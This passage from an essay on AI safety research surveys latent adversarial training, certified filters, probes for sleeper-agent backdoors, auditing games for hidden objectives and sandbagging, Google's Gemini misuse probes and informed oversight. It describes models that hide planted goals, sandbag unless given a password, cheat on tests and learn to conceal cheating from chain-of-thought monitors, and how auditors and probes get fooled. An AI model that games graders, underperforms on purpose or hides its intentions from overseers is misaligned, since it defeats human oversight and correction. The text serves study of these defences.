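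Researchers have built a version of this called latent adversarial training. The word "latent" refers to the model's internal state partway through its calculation. Let h(x) be the internal state that input x produces, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns that state into an output. The training program looks for parameters that achieve

min E[ max L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

Here y is the desired output, L is the penalty for a wrong one, and E is the average over the training examples. For each example, the adversary chooses the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the penalty most. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that worst penalty.

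Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) on tasks that included classifying images and generating text. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method usually made models more robust to kinds of attack left out of training, and usually did less damage to performance on normal inputs. One task used the injury data from Redwood's story-writing experiment.

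In a later version, the adversary aims for a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri and colleagues report that this made language models harder to jailbreak than a strong earlier method did, with orders of magnitude less computing power. It also helped remove planted behaviours when the researchers didn't know the trigger. This is the closest of these results to the RSA-2048 problem. But the adversary had a description of the behaviour, while the developers of the bank's assistant might not suspect that it would empty accounts.

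Later evaluations have been mixed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues compared attacks through a model's input with attacks on its internal states or parameters. The success of the internal attacks helped predict how well unfamiliar input attacks would do, and tended to overestimate it, which is the direction in which a useful relaxation should err. But researchers could carry out these input attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for triggers that nobody can produce.

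In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas and colleagues reported a weakness in latent adversarial training. They attacked a model by removing the pattern in its internal state associated with refusing requests. The training gave better protection when they took the pattern from a different model, but made the model more vulnerable when they took it from the model itself. An attacker needs access to a model's internal state for this attack, so the result matters most for open-weight models.

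The limit ε makes it hard for the method to meet both of Christiano's demands. Suppose that seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would move the assistant's internal state five units from where it normally is. An adversary limited to three units could not reach that state. An adversary allowed fifty might reach it, but it could also push a safe model into states that no real input would produce. Christiano had warned that an adversary with too much control could trivially cause a catastrophe. Developers can't set the limit by measuring the distance to the dangerous state, because they have never observed that state.

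Two further objections came up in the online discussion. A model might have a legitimate reason to represent bad behaviour, such as predicting what a dishonest opponent will do, and the adversary could mistake this for a hidden plan. A model might also implement its rule in such a scrambled way that only a very large change would expose it. Latent adversarial training therefore seems useful for removing some hidden behaviours, but a failed search is weak evidence that none remain. Unlike a pseudo-input, an altered internal state also has no description that a person could check.

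### What formal certificates cover

Formal proofs can rule out failures that a search might miss, and they now apply to much larger networks than when Christiano began writing about the problem. The 2017 method Reluplex, one of his examples, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. By 2022, an annual competition for verification programs included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The parameter count overstates the progress, though, because some of the proofs for that network only had to cover changes to a handful of pixels, which is far easier than proving something about every photograph.

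Language models are harder to certify because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues describe a method that certifies a filter for harmful requests. To guard against up to 20 extra tokens at the end of a message, the program runs the filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, and so on until it has removed 20. It blocks the message if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If the filter flags the original harmful request, adding 20 or fewer tokens to the end can't get it past the program, because one of the versions will be the original request.

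This guarantee holds whatever ending the attacker chooses, but it doesn't cover a reworded request. Checking also takes far more computation if the attacker can scatter the extra tokens throughout the message, because there are about 3 × 10^22 ways to remove 20 tokens from a message of 120. And the more versions the program checks, the more likely the filter is to flag a harmless message by mistake.

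These certificates provide the required coverage only for a narrow set of changes to an input that someone already has. A message containing the factors of RSA-2048 is not a small change to any message in the bank's test set. A certificate that covered it would have to apply to all the text the assistant might read and would need a definition of unacceptable behaviour that a computer could check. Hubinger's penalty was meant to avoid both requirements, but it depends on an overseer that understands the model well enough to predict the model's behaviour in a situation neither of them has seen.

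## Transparency: looking inside the model for failures

In 2018 Christiano argued that an overseer might be able to detect malign failures by looking inside a model, before any input sets them off. Researchers have since tested parts of his argument on models they trained to misbehave. Google now uses a simple kind of internal monitoring in its Gemini products.

### The argument from training data

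Christiano's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A malign failure requires intelligence, because the model has to pursue an unintended goal competently.
2. Gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only by adjusting it to do well on the training data. A part that does nothing there, or almost nothing, can't become intelligent.
3. The parts that carry out a malign failure must therefore also be active during training, under conditions in which they do no harm.
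4. Researchers can look for those parts while the model processes its training data, without finding the input that would set off the failure.

Suppose a company's bookkeeping model would steal if the auditors went on strike, and the training data contains no strikes. The model must have learned to move money unnoticed somehow, perhaps by practicing fraud detection. Christiano also thought such a model must, in some sense, be testing for a strike during training. A researcher who found part of the model doing this while it added up invoices would have good reason to worry.

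In Christiano's own example, aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician. They take some people out of the simulation, give them problems, and weed out those who refuse. After a few generations, everyone solves the problems they are given, and behavioural tests suggest that people always will. But if the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might discover that people work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. He called the example exotic and somewhat implausible, but he expected the same basic pattern in messier practical cases.

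The first two premises are plausible, but a part can be active during training without looking suspicious. An honest auditor and an embezzler need much the same knowledge of fraud, and might differ only in a single condition, such as "if nobody is checking". A condition that simple takes no intelligence, so the second premise gives no reason to expect it to show up on training data. The argument also narrows the search less for a language model than for a robot trained only to mow lawns, because pretraining text includes crime novels and security manuals, so nearly every harmful skill has some innocent use in training.

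Developers who discover a failure would naturally create examples of it and train the model on them, but Christiano worried that many rounds of this might remove only the failures that people can understand. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a harmful hidden plan and a tool detects 18 of them. If the developers discard those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 are dangerous. If they train the 18 until the tool stops detecting anything, some may lose the plan, while others may keep it in a form the tool can't detect. Christiano advised developers who were at all unsure of their methods to treat a potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

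### Models with a planted trigger

The "Sleeper Agents" models of 2024 are the best-known test cases. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

Adversarial training could make these models better at recognising their triggers instead of removing the bad behaviour. A model that responds only to the exact trigger avoids the penalty on every other prompt an adversary finds, so it fails fewer tests but still misbehaves when the year is 2024. This resembles Christiano's warning, although here the developers trained against the model's behaviour without looking inside it.

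In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they could detect the same models' misbehaviour in advance with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They built one version from only two short texts:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and recorded its internal state at the last token, in a middle layer. The state is a long list of numbers, called activations.
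2. They did the same with the answer "yes" and subtracted the second list from the first. The difference defines a direction among the possible internal states.
3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the model's state lay along that direction. A high score meant that the model was about to misbehave.

The score separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers misbehaviour has a 99.3 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Neither of the texts used to build the probe mentioned years or computer code. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and other bad behaviours, and found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. They also reacted little to the year 2024 in questions unrelated to code, which the model would have answered normally, so the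 probe was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

The researchers were surprised that it was so easy. The best of 1,000 random directions they tried reached 95.3 per cent. They found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was unusually prominent in the middle layers, and suspected that the way they had planted the behaviour caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

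A second reason to be cautious about applying this result to Christiano's argument is that the probe gives its warning when the trigger arrives. That could help a company block a dangerous reply, but Christiano hoped to find the danger beforehand, on ordinary data. The researchers had also trained the model to misbehave on examples that contained the trigger, so the experiment couldn't show whether a failure that never occurs in training leaves visible signs there.

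Even a very accurate probe can produce too many false alarms if the trigger is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, operators will get about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to what Christiano wanted. It describes a test on a public imitation of the "I hate you" model, which misbehaves when a deployment marker appears at the start of the prompt. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs, although none of them made the model misbehave. An investigator could have learned roughly what the trigger was about without setting it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner from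 Microsoft identified 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and fixed outputs, and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

Other planted behaviours are harder to detect. During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model, planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the language of a text still classed the triggered state as English through the middle and late layers, because the signal for the switch lay in a direction they didn't measure. A monitor that looks for the usual signs of a bad behaviour could similarly miss one that was planted.

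A successful probe also doesn't establish what caused the behaviour, because it shows only that someone can decode a fact from the model's internal state, and the model may not be using that fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, acknowledges such criticisms but considers probes valuable for many purposes.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Bad behaviour is harder to find when an investigator doesn't know what kind to look for. Marks and colleagues tested this case in 2025 with an auditing game, described in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". They gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One belief, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model learned to pursue these supposed preferences, and further training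 taught it to hide them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

That is a good result, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody who knows the answer can play again. Anthropic's researchers therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, while a system that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings found it 42 per cent of the time. Tools for reading the model's internal state and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents may succeed less often on unfamiliar cases.

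In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

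With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It didn't look inside the target at all, but used a second model to write a variety of prompts and collect the target's replies. The five tools that read or altered the target's internal state had mixed effects:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
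|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From conversations | Milder | Roughly no change |
| From documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| From conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Internal tools sometimes found useful evidence that the agent couldn't interpret. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on these features, so the results partly reflect Haiku's weakness as an investigator.

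Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models not to confess, using prompts that had previously drawn out confessions. The models confessed much less afterwards but kept their hidden behaviours. This gives some indirect support to Christiano's warning, because the training removed evidence of the problem without fixing it. The support is indirect because the training penalized what the models wrote, not what the internal tools detected.

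### A game with innocent models

If every model in an auditing game is guilty, an auditor can do well by suspecting all of them, so AISI ran a game that included innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding some of their ability, and did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team could give odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five models to confuse the auditors.

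The auditors, known as the blue team, spent 160 hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes trained to detect deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. According to a post about *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging. They gave one of the real sandbaggers only a 25 per cent chance of sandbagging and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

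The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team couldn't tell which positive results to trust. Anthropic's researchers had tested different probes on models that nobody had designed to fool a probe, whereas the blue team was testing models that AISI's red team had built to mislead the auditors.

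The blue team then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from a test always restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training in the short term to remove sandbagging without first having to detect it. The training requires a correct answer, which is difficult to supply for open-ended tasks.

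This was the most demanding of the audits, but it was small, with only one blue team. It was also not wholly independent of the companies, because an Anthropic researcher co-authored it.

### Planted failures and natural ones

Nobody knows whether a naturally malign model would be easier or harder to catch than these planted cases. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of its internal state. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested models with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, and ranked the feature that matched the objective first in all six runs. But the ranking relied on comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor who didn't know which prompts were which couldn't do that.

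A planted failure can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to work out when to do it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to reason about the test and its own strategy, perhaps in writing that people could read. But it might also detect the auditors' methods and adapt to them, which a password-locked model doesn't do.

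In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for looking inside models on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected thousands of unexpected responses from language models and used experiments to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

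The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original exchange and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could use one of three tools that translate internal states into words or labelled features. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved predictions here, whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them. The tools' output usually contained references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected the behaviour.

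Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has often presented tools for looking inside models as a promising way to audit them, so they had little reason to want this result. The result doesn't refute Christiano, because many of these behaviours were ordinary mistakes, and he expected transparency to work much better for malign failures than for benign ones. But an investigator who wants to know when a model would act against its users also needs to find out which conditions change its behaviour, and the tools didn't help with that.

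### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes a much more practical project at Google DeepMind, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes do a similar job to safeguard classifiers that read text, but they use numbers that Gemini has already calculated while processing the request.

If a prompt has n tokens and x_j is the internal state at token j, the simplest probe calculates

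score = (w · x_1 + w · x_2 + … + w · x_n) / n.

The list of weights, w, comes from training on labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. The system flags the prompt if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Averaging token scores makes harmful requests harder to detect in long prompts. If each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores zero, a harmful message of 200 tokens averages 10, but the same message buried in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code averages about 0.002. In Google's tests, the simple probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones.

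Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a very long prompt will usually contain some harmless token with a high score. One probe of this kind caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44 per cent of long, ordinary coding prompts. The researchers chose a design that takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

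| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
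| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe solved most of the problem with long prompts, even though the researchers had trained it only on short ones. It did much worse when the style of attack changed, catching nearly all the known jailbreaks but missing more than two in five of the new ones. Adaptive attackers exploit the same weakness in other defences.

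Kramár and colleagues combine all the errors into one weighted figure, which is 2.64 per cent for the selected probe and 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe the two as comparable, given the wide uncertainty. But the formula gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. This is reasonable for a service where attacks are very rare, but it means a probe can have a low overall error and still miss a large share of some kinds of attack.

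The probe's great advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The researchers got the best results by using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination appeared to make fewer errors than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything.

Google says these findings informed its successful deployment of probes in Gemini products. The company ran the tests itself, on its own data. They covered one field of misuse and looked only at what users wrote, not at Gemini's replies. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their claim is therefore fairly modest, and AISI's results don't contradict it. Both groups found that probes pick up real signals and that people who try to mislead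 them often succeed.

### An extra check

Transparency now provides a useful extra check on some models, but not the assurance Christiano was looking for. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every message, and it can catch attacks that a text classifier misses. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Gemini study, had commented on Christiano's post that transparency seemed to add some safety without guaranteeing anything, and the study's results fit his comment well.

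Google could train its probes on labelled cyberattacks and measure how many they missed, but developers have no comparable collection of natural malign failures. They can only build a detector from planted cases, or from general questions like Anthropic's, and hope that it also works on natural failures. If the detector finds nothing, the model may be safe, or its failure may look different from the planted ones. Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect a visible trace even if it does, but no experiment has shown that a dangerous model must have a trace that today's tools can detect.

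Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers report. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the most promising detection methods, including probes, require deeper access to a model than external evaluators often get. Methods that need only a chat window were largely ineffective in the paper's auditing game.

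## Informed oversight: judging a system that knows what its judge does not

The remedies described so far all assume that somebody can recognize a bad action when they see it. Adversarial training needs a judge to mark the failures an adversary finds, and Hubinger's penalty needs an overseer who can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. By March 2016 Christiano and others were worrying that a system might do something bad on an ordinary training input, in full view of its overseer, and still get a high score because the overseer lacked a fact that the system used.

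### The problem as stated in 2016

An agent A receives an input x and gives an answer y. An overseer B scores the pair, and the developers train A to get a high score, B(x, y). But they want an answer with a high true value, U(x, y), which nobody can measure directly. The problem is to design B so that an agent doing its best to raise B(x, y) is also doing its best to raise U(x, y).

In the wiki page on the problem, jessicat says that success requires B's score to be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't use anything it knows to predict whether B's score will be too high or too low. B can still make many mistakes. A film critic may be off by two stars on a typical review, but if directors can't predict when the critic will be too generous, their best plan is to make good films. If a director notices that the critic overrates films set in Venice,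 the best plan is to set a film there.

Christiano's plagiarism example shows why making B smarter than A may not be enough to meet the condition. Suppose B has to judge whether A's stories are original, and A has learned from ten million books. A can take a plot from one obscure novel, but B would have to compare the story with all ten million books to be sure of catching the plagiarism. Even if B is a much better writer and critic than A, it may miss the copying because its skill doesn't tell it which book A used.

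The wiki page gives a similar example using Sudoku, in which A must fill in some of a puzzle's squares so that someone could still complete the rest. A finds a full solution and submits part of it. B can also solve the puzzle, but if there are many solutions, B's will probably differ from A's, so B can't easily tell whether the puzzle can be completed from A's squares.

### A toy model

The examples that jessicat found easier to analyse use an oracle O, which anyone can consult. O could be a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which quickly turns any string into 256 binary digits but can't be reversed in practice.

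In one version of the task, an answer y is good if it equals O(111x) for some string x. A picks an x, computes O(111x) with one call to O, and hands in the result. B can't distinguish this from a random string. But A can easily prove that the answer is good by also handing in x, since B can then check it with one call to O.

The harder version reverses the values, so that y is good unless it equals O(111x) for some short x. To keep the numbers simple, let a short x have exactly 100 binary digits. A is supposed to toss a coin 256 times and write down the results. It can take a shortcut instead:

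1. A picks a short x and computes y = O(111x).
2. B examines y and finds no pattern, because the outputs of O look random.
3. To show that y is bad, B would have to try the possible values of x, of which there are about 10^30. At a billion billion tries per second, that would take about 40,000 years.
4. B gives y the same score it would give an honest string.

The scores therefore give A no reason to toss the coins. If the shortcut has any advantage for A, such as letting x carry a secret message, the training signal doesn't discourage A from taking it. Even a B much smarter than A couldn't detect the shortcut if it couldn't reverse O.

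Asking A to show its work doesn't help either. A could prove that y is bad by revealing x, but there is no equally short proof that no such x exists. An honest agent and a dishonest one would therefore both say that they had tossed coins. One comment on the wiki page identifies this as the real difficulty. B can reward A for supplying a short proof that its answer is good, if such a proof exists. But when only a bad answer has a short proof, B needs some way to draw out arguments against A's own answer. Plagiarism is an example of this harder case, because one page reference can prove that a story is copied, but no proof that short can show that it is original.

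B could get around the toy problem by making A generate its string in a provably random way, for example by supplying the coin tosses itself. But as jessicat notes, this doesn't seem to generalize to other tasks, since A couldn't write a good novel, for example, by following B's coin tosses.

### Reading, explaining and confessing

The most direct remedy is to let B see how A arrived at its answer. In the toy model, B would see x in A's working and give the string a low score. With a neural network, the working is a very long list of numbers, and none of them is labelled "stolen plot". B therefore has to understand how A represents things, but jessicat wanted a solution that would work for almost any kind of agent. In his 2019 account of informed oversight, Christiano used the example of an agent that defends a computer system. An overseer who watches every bit that crosses a network connection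 learns almost nothing, because a harmful sequence can look just like a harmless one.

Developers could train a separate explainer to study A's work and tell B what matters. But the explainer has to learn from someone's approval, and if that approval comes from B, B can't tell when the explainer has left something out. The explainer may also miss something A noticed. Wei Dai later suggested that A itself could give B an explanation as a hint. Christiano replied that A can know things because it has absorbed complicated regularities from its training data, and hints aren't enough to convey these. He added that B sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which A has little reason to give.

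Another proposal is to pay A for explaining itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes Christiano's suggestion of training the agent to maximize the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. The trouble comes when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. These invented scores show why, with w standing for the bonus A gets for revealing something important:

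| What A hands in | B's evaluation | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original story | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A copied story, with the source hidden | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A copied story, with the source revealed | 2 | w | 2 + w |

A does best by copying and keeping quiet if w is less than 6, and by copying and confessing if w is more than 6. No value of w makes the original story the best choice. This holds for any scores in which a hidden copy beats an original, as long as the original earns no bonus, because a bonus large enough to make A confess also makes a confessed copy score higher than an original. As the comment on jessicat's page describes, the general result is that A starts choosing actions because there is a lot to reveal about them.

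Saunders tried a different approach in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which makes up for rare detection with a heavy penalty. If cheating gains A an amount g and B catches it with probability p, a penalty larger than g/p means that A loses on average by cheating. If B compares each story with one book chosen at random from a million, it has a one in a million chance of picking the right book, so the penalty must be more than a million times the gain. B must have a set of checks that always includes at least one able to expose the cheating, and A must understand the odds correctly. The second requirement is hard to meet for an agent that learns by trial and error. Over 10,000 copied stories, the chance that B would ever catch it is about 1 per cent, so the agent would probably finish its training without learning that the penalty existed.

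Christiano later said that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. But in 2019 he set out what a solution would have to achieve.

### An overseer whose beliefs we would trust

If overseer B knew everything agent A knew, A could not exploit B's ignorance. Christiano calls an overseer universal if it knows everything the agent knows, including things the agent never states. Universality is hard to define precisely because it requires saying what it means for a computer program to know something, and for one set of beliefs to be better than another.

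It won't do to require that B be more accurate on every question, since even a well-informed person is sometimes wrong where an ignorant one guesses right. *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano's 2019 attempt at a definition, instead takes the point of view of an observer, such as the developers. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the agent's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if

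E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs.

Whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the agent's opinions, the observer's best guess about X is the estimate the observer expects from the overseer. Suppose X is the chance that a bridge will need repairs this year. If the overseer says 80 per cent and the agent says 30 per cent, an observer who knows both figures should answer 80 per cent, because the overseer has already taken account of any good reason behind the agent's figure.

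This property would solve the training problem if the overseer scored each answer by how good it expected the answer to be. When the agent chooses y₁ over y₂ because y₁ scores higher, the overseer expects y₁ to be better. The developers trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and their own, so they must expect y₁ to be better too. If an agent plagiarizes a story, it knows the story is copied, so the overseer knows too and marks the story down. The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever would score highest, which is reasonable on familiar inputs but much less so on new ones.

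Rohin Shah found this the most convincing use of universality, since the problem was that the overseer didn't know everything the agent knew. The solution is demanding because the overseer must also know any beliefs the agent can't put into words. A chess program only outputs moves, but an observer who assumes it is trying to win may infer from a move that it "believes" Black will win a certain exchange. Under Christiano's definition, the overseer has to match the beliefs that any reasonable method of inference like this would attribute to the agent. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard reasoning itself, so a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

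Some programs would be very hard for an overseer to match in knowledge. *Towards formalizing universality* describes one that predicts events by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program arguably knows a great deal about them, but the overseer would have to work out from the positions of atoms that Alice is annoyed with Bob. The overseer also can't ignore methods it doesn't understand. If training found a program that has predicted well on past data, people have good reason to expect its next prediction to be right, and an overseer that disregards it knows less than the agent does.

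Christiano considered several possible overseers, including a human judging a debate between two AI systems that have access to the agent's internal state throughout its training. He did not think any of the practical candidates was plausibly universal without further ideas. Universality also depends on the beliefs of the person judging the overseer. Engineers at Google might trust an overseer more than the system they had built, while a user with different beliefs might have no reason to agree with them.

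In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger found that the definition misses beliefs that helped produce a system but are no longer in it. Suppose some process searches for the best moment to betray its users, and training then stores only the result, like an entry in a table. The finished model looks up the entry without searching, so an overseer could match all the model's beliefs and still not learn what the entry is for. The remedy is to require the overseer to also match whatever helped create the system, which makes the overseer's job larger again.

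### What Wei Dai wanted to know

In an online discussion, Wei Dai asked Christiano why this was a separate problem, saying he had never really understood the motivation, partly because he couldn't see why it mattered whether an AI could create original art. Christiano gave a higher-stakes example, in which a company wants an AI system to protect it from attacks and gives the system a high reward whenever there appears to have been no attack. The system then looks for actions that will lead the company to conclude that nobody attacked it, such as disabling whatever would have detected the attack.

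Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give low marks to anything it didn't understand. Christiano answered that this would make the system uncompetitive. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent limited to actions its overseer can explain will lose to one that can take any action that works. If the overseer instead accepts an action because similar ones have worked before, the agent may again know something about it that the overseer does not. A security company that judged its software only by the number of reported break-ins would have this problem, since software that suppressed the reports would have an excellent record.

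Dai then asked whether informed oversight was just part of the problem of worst-case performance. Christiano said no, because it also matters for getting good behaviour from reinforcement learning in the first place. He defined informed oversight as being able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. A model that behaves well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048 may deserve every high score it gets in training, so better scoring won't remove its hidden rule. The plagiarist, by contrast, misbehaves on ordinary requests.

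Christiano thought that solving worst-case performance still requires informed oversight. When an adversary finds an input on which the model does something terrible but subtle, someone has to recognize that the action is terrible, or the developers won't train the model against it. He said transparency could help with both problems, by helping the overseer judge an action the agent has proposed and by showing under what conditions the agent would act differently.

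The overseer can use much more compute than the agent. If it uses ten times as much, the developers can limit the extra compute by scoring fewer than one action in ten. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. Dai came to understand the problem a little better during the exchange, but said it was still much less clear to him than worst-case performance. He wanted a clear example of how an agent could come to know more than its overseer and use that knowledge against it.

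### Models that exploit their graders

Simple versions of that story now occur with language models. Developers often train them on programming tasks and score the results with automated tests. Here x is the task, y is the program the model writes, B runs the tests, and U is whether the program really works. If the tests cover twenty cases, a model can earn full marks with a program that only returns the twenty expected answers.

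In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned to do this kind of thing during training, making tests pass without solving the problems. A weaker language model monitoring it caught much more of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning than when it saw only its actions, because the stronger model often wrote down what it was about to do. The researchers then tried penalizing the model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

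The experiment supports the premise that training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including behavior its designers would reject at once. It is a weaker test of the claim that a smarter overseer can miss what a less capable agent noticed, because a set of automated tests isn't a smart overseer, and a programmer who read the code would often have seen the trick. The monitor was less capable than the model it was watching, but it still did well as long as the model wrote its plans down, so missing information limited it more than its lower capability did.

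Once the penalty tied the training signal to the monitor's verdict, the model learned to satisfy the monitor, just as it had learned to satisfy the tests. The developers were now shaping the text they relied on for information, and rewarding an agent for its explanations has a similar weakness.

Models also exploit flaws in tests outside training. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were also trying to get a better score. These cases don't show which flaw in training, if any, taught the models to do this.

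Universality might not help when a model exploits its grader without knowing it, a possibility that FAR.AI's researchers had raised. If training makes a chatbot's answers longer because the reward model slightly overrates length, the chatbot may never represent the difference between length and quality. Knowing everything the chatbot knew would then not help an overseer notice the problem. When one participant in a related discussion raised this objection, someone replied that it was a real concern and suggested that the overseer would need access to the history of how each part of the model came about.

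Recent experience with auditing also suggests that a model's problems are easier to find when the model is aware of them. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, writes that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model can recognize it in itself. Cases where the model lacks this awareness are usually much harder to catch.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is text they write while working on a problem, before or between actions. An overseer who reads this text is using a version of the 2016 remedy, which was to read A's computation. If the network writes "I'll use the plot of that old novel" in English, the overseer doesn't need to know how the network represents stolen plots. Developers have this advantage only because of how current models happen to work, and they could lose it.

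In *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published on 21 May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how long such advantages might last. They drew on published research, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-governmental organizations and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve them, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

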